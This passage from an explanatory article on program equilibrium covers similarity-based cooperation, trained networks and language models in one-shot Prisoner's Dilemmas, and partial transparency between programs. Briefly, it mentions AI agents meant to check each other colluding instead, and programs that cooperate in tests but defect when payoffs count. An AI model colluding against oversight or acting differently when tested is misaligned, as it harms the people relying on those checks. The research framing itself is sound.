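An experiment closer to Kosoy's proposal would give a language model a new opponent for each one-shot game, limit its time to read the code, and let it keep notes between games. Researchers could then estimate policy regret by rerunning each opponent's program against other programs the model might have submitted. For example, if an opponent defected against the model's program but would have cooperated with a copy of DupocBot, the rerun would show how many points the model lost by not submitting DupocBot. Rerunning the programs is enough only if opponents do not change them in response to earlier games. If they do, as in the meta-rounds with Kimi K2, researchers would also have to rerun the models that wrote the programs.

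## What if agents see only part of each other's code?

Agents can rarely read all of each other's code. A company may let others query its AI system but keep the parameters secret, and two agents may know only that they run on the same base model. Full access is also hard to use, because a neural network that reads another network needs an input as large as that network, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the source code with a single number that measures how different the two players' programs are.

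The number has to be credible, just as the code that agents display has to be the code they run. A mediator that both players trust could supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they both came from the same code base.

### Cooperating with similar programs

In the simplest example, each player picks a threshold θ, and the player's program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. Program i observes

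|θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is random noise, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and independent for the two programs. If player 1 picks 0.5 and player 2 picks 0.75, the true difference is 0.25. Program 1 then cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and program 2 cooperates half the time.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in this example has a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. Each player then gets 3 points if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting. If both players pick a threshold of 1, the true difference is zero and the noise never exceeds the threshold, so both programs always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers their threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2.

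1. The true difference is now x.
2. Program 1 cooperates if x + Z₁ ≤ 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x.
3. Program 2 cooperates if x + Z₂ ≤ 1, which has probability 1 − x.
4. Player 1 expects 3(1 − x) + 2x = 3 − x.

Player 1 defects twice as often as player 2, but player 1 gains only 1 point from each of its own defections and loses 3 points from each of player 2's. Lowering the threshold further makes things worse, because program 1 already defects every time. Raising it above 1 also makes the programs less similar, and it cannot make program 1 cooperate more often. The two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

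A small mismatch reduces cooperation much less here than with CliqueBot. If one player picks 0.95 by mistake, the programs still cooperate 90% and 95% of the time.

The result depends on the payoffs. With a temptation payoff of 5, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, and player 1's expected payoff is 3 + x − 2x². This peaks at 3.125 when x = 1/4, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both programs to use a threshold of 1. The highest common threshold that is still an equilibrium is 2/3. Each program then cooperates two thirds of the time, and each player gets about 2.56.

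The amount of noise makes no difference, because players can double their thresholds if the noise doubles. But if the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no equilibrium gives full cooperation. Any threshold that the noise can exceed leads to some defection, and a program that cooperates whatever it observes can be exploited.

Many equilibria remain. With a temptation payoff of 4, every common threshold from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. Each player gets 1 at a threshold of 0, 2 at 0.5, and 3 at 1. The players still need to agree on a threshold, but none of these outcomes favours one player over the other.

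### Which outcomes can one number sustain?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that agents who see only a single number, measuring how different their programs are, can sustain every outcome that agents with full access to each other's code can. For any outcome that gives each player at least their threat point, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure needs only two values, 0 when two particular programs meet and 1 otherwise. Each of these programs plays its part in the agreed outcome when it observes 0 and punishes the opponent when it observes 1.

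This is Tennenholtz's proof with the comparison moved out of the programs and into the measure. It shows what a measure can do when it is designed for one agreement, and some of these measures are very odd. For example, the proof allows an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time, and they get 2 and 3.33 respectively. This requires a measure that rates two different programs as alike and two copies of the same program as different.

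Another theorem excludes such measures. It applies to symmetric games in which each payoff is a sum of separate amounts for the two players' moves, and it places three conditions on the measure:

- A program never looks more similar to another program than to its own copy.
- The measure treats both players the same way.
- A player can choose any behaviour and still look as different from the opponent as possible, so a high number reveals nothing about what the player will do.

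Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in an equilibrium if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The idea of the proof is that a player who earned less could submit a copy of the other player's program. The two programs would then look more similar, and in equilibrium, programs treat similar opponents better.

When each program can read all of the other's code, an equilibrium can give one player 3.8 and the other 1.8, with no way to raise one payoff without lowering the other. A natural measure of similarity rules out such unequal outcomes in the game with a temptation payoff of 4. The theorem does not cover a temptation payoff of 5, where the gain from defecting depends on the opponent's move. It also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium.

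### Can neural networks learn this?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each move is a mathematical function. A player cooperates more the closer its function is to a fixed "cooperate" function, and defects more the closer it is to a fixed "defect" function. Full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection gives each −5. Each network receives the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. Training alternates between the networks, improving each one's own payoff against the other's current version.

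When the networks started from random parameters, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents raises a network's payoff if the opponent does the same. Against almost any other opponent, the best response is to defect, so neither network gains by adopting this policy first.

The researchers then trained each network separately before the two met. Each network learned to do well against a copy of itself and against networks with random parameters, which taught it to cooperate with the copy and defect against the others. After this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

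The preparation supplies most of the solution, so the experiment shows that this kind of cooperation can survive further learning, but not that networks discover it unaided. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, but less once they trained against each other. Random networks are also a poor substitute for trained defectors, which may look much more like cooperative networks than random ones do.

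### Telling language models how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and collected ten answers from each model at every score. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but this fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

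Some models treated the score as the probability q that the other player would make the same move. Their conclusion then depends on what they assume the other player does otherwise. If they assume it makes the opposite move, the threshold for cooperating at the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is again 5/7. If they assume it defects, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when q is above 1/3. Kundu and colleagues found the second assumption more common.

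They also define an equilibrium for players who, when considering a switch of strategy, roughly assume that the opponent will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise will not change. When b is zero, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is one, both players must use the strategy that is best if both use it. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and allowing players to randomise, mutual defection is an equilibrium only if b is at most 1/4, and full cooperation only if b is at least 2/3.

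But several models responded to signals that carried no information. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another test, Gemini and Claude responded to random scores. In the theory, a score that never varies leaves only the equilibria of the base game, which here means mutual defection. An opponent who knew that a model cooperates on an uninformative signal could defect and get the highest payoff.

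### Beliefs about the opponent's program

A similarity score gives a program no information about what a dissimilar opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues study a richer kind of partial access, in which a program receives a belief that assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief the program receives for each possible opponent.

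With full access, the belief always gives probability 1 to the real opponent. If the belief is instead the same whatever the opponent submits, a program learns nothing about its opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the base game.

Duclaux and colleagues treat the map as a design choice, partly because cooperation between AI agents may be unwanted. Agents meant to check each other could instead collude and harm the people who rely on those checks.

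In this model, a program acts on its belief about its opponent by working out which of the possible opponents it would cooperate with. It cooperates if their total probability is at least α. A higher α makes the program more cautious.

Suppose the only programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot. A belief gives probability w to the real opponent and splits the rest equally between the other two. DupocBot would cooperate with CooperateBot and with a copy of itself, so its total probability for those two programs is (1 + w)/2 when it faces a copy and 1 − w when it faces DefectBot.

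| Probability of the real opponent (w) | Total against a copy | Total against DefectBot | With α = 0.8, DupocBot cooperates with | With α = 0.5, DupocBot cooperates with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | the copy | the copy |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | the copy | the copy |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | the copy | the copy |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | neither | both |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | neither | both |

With w = 0.8, two DupocBots cooperate at either level of caution, and neither player gains by switching to one of the other two programs. With w = 0.4, the cautious DupocBots defect against each other, and DefectBot exploits the less cautious ones. DupocBot is no longer protected against exploitation because it can prove what each possible opponent would do, but not which one it faces.

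### Information that does not help

Some information about the opponent may be useless. Suppose a player can always replace their program with one that makes a different move but leaves the opponent with the same belief. The opponent then cannot react to the replacement, and so cannot punish defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the equilibria without randomising have exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game.

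The example shows this if we add a program called TwinBot, which always defects but produces the same belief as DupocBot. Suppose that belief gives probability 0.4 to each of these two and 0.1 to each of the other two programs. DupocBot's total is then 0.5, whether it faces a copy of itself or TwinBot. If α is 0.8, it defects against both. If α is 0.5, it cooperates with both, and a player who submits TwinBot gets 5. The belief still distinguishes DupocBot and TwinBot from CooperateBot and DefectBot, but this doesn't help DupocBot cooperate safely.

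The same problem arises when players can only test each other's programs. If a program can distinguish the tests from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and defect when the payoffs count.

### The experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues then calculated how much cooperation different levels of transparency allow among eight programs. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, the same as 4, 3, 1 and 0 with one point subtracted from each. The library contained CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate their opponent against other programs:

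- TitForTatBot makes the move that its opponent would make against CooperateBot.
- DBot makes the opposite of the move that its opponent would make against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.

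With full access, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player randomises over CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate 61% of the time.

Every fully cooperative equilibrium includes DupocBot. In a mixture of CooperateBot and DupocBot, a defector earns 3 points from each CooperateBot and nothing from each DupocBot. If DupocBot makes up less than a third of the mixture, the defector averages more than the 2 points it would get by cooperating. TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot, so it can replace some of the DupocBots. But OBot exploits TitForTatBot, so DupocBot's share can fall only to one ninth.

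Duclaux and colleagues ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. With full access, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 of them.

### How much transparency does cooperation need?

For partial access, Duclaux and colleagues built beliefs from two measures of the distance between programs. The behavioural measure counts the opponents in the library against which two programs make different moves. DupocBot and CupodBot, for example, differ against two of the eight opponents. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's source code into that of the other, relative to the size of the larger program.

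If the real opponent is program A, the belief gives program B a probability proportional to

exp( −distance(A, B) / τ ).

The formula has the same form as the one for thermodynamic equilibrium. When the temperature τ is close to zero, nearly all the probability is on the real opponent, and as τ becomes very high, the eight programs become about equally likely.

The two measures need a common scale. Suppose somebody picks the opponent at random, then draws one program at random from the resulting belief. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that this draw removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information. If the draw narrowed them to two equally likely ones, it would remove 2 of the 3 bits, and the transparency level would be 0.67.

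Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a sharp transparency threshold and remains one at every higher level tested. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replicator dynamics change at the same thresholds. With the behavioural measure and α = 0.8, every simulated population ends in mutual defection at a transparency level of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioural measure, where they cycle without settling and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

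Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove in general that more transparency leads to more cooperation. A more informative belief makes deviations easier to detect, but it can also change how the programs behave towards each other.

### How far the results depend on the library

With full access, the results depend little on which programs are in the library. Duclaux and colleagues tried libraries of seven, eight, ten and twelve programs, and all four had the same three levels of cooperation in equilibrium. Every population reached full cooperation with three of the libraries, and 97.5% of populations did with the library of ten. That library included a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. DefectBot can exploit this program while DupocBot earns nothing from it, which makes it harder for DupocBot to spread when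 it is rare.

They varied the library only for full access, so the thresholds in the table apply to one set of eight programs. Adding a program could change them considerably, as TwinBot did in the smaller example. Two of the matchups, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, also depend on the open question about proof lengths. If the answer is the opposite of the one they assumed, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation with full access. But with partial access there is no longer a single threshold, and at high levels of caution, cooperation also appears in separate ranges of low transparency. In that case, DupocBot and CupodBot would make the same moves against all eight programs, so the behavioural measure could not distinguish them.

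The thresholds depend even more on how the programs use their beliefs. In the main results, every program differs from every other on both measures, so the real opponent is always the most likely program in the belief at any transparency level above zero. A program could therefore identify its opponent by picking the most likely candidate, but none of the eight programs does this. Instead, they add up probabilities as if they were uncertain who the opponent is. If the library included versions that picked the most likely candidate, two such DupocBots could cooperate at transparency levels far below those in the table.
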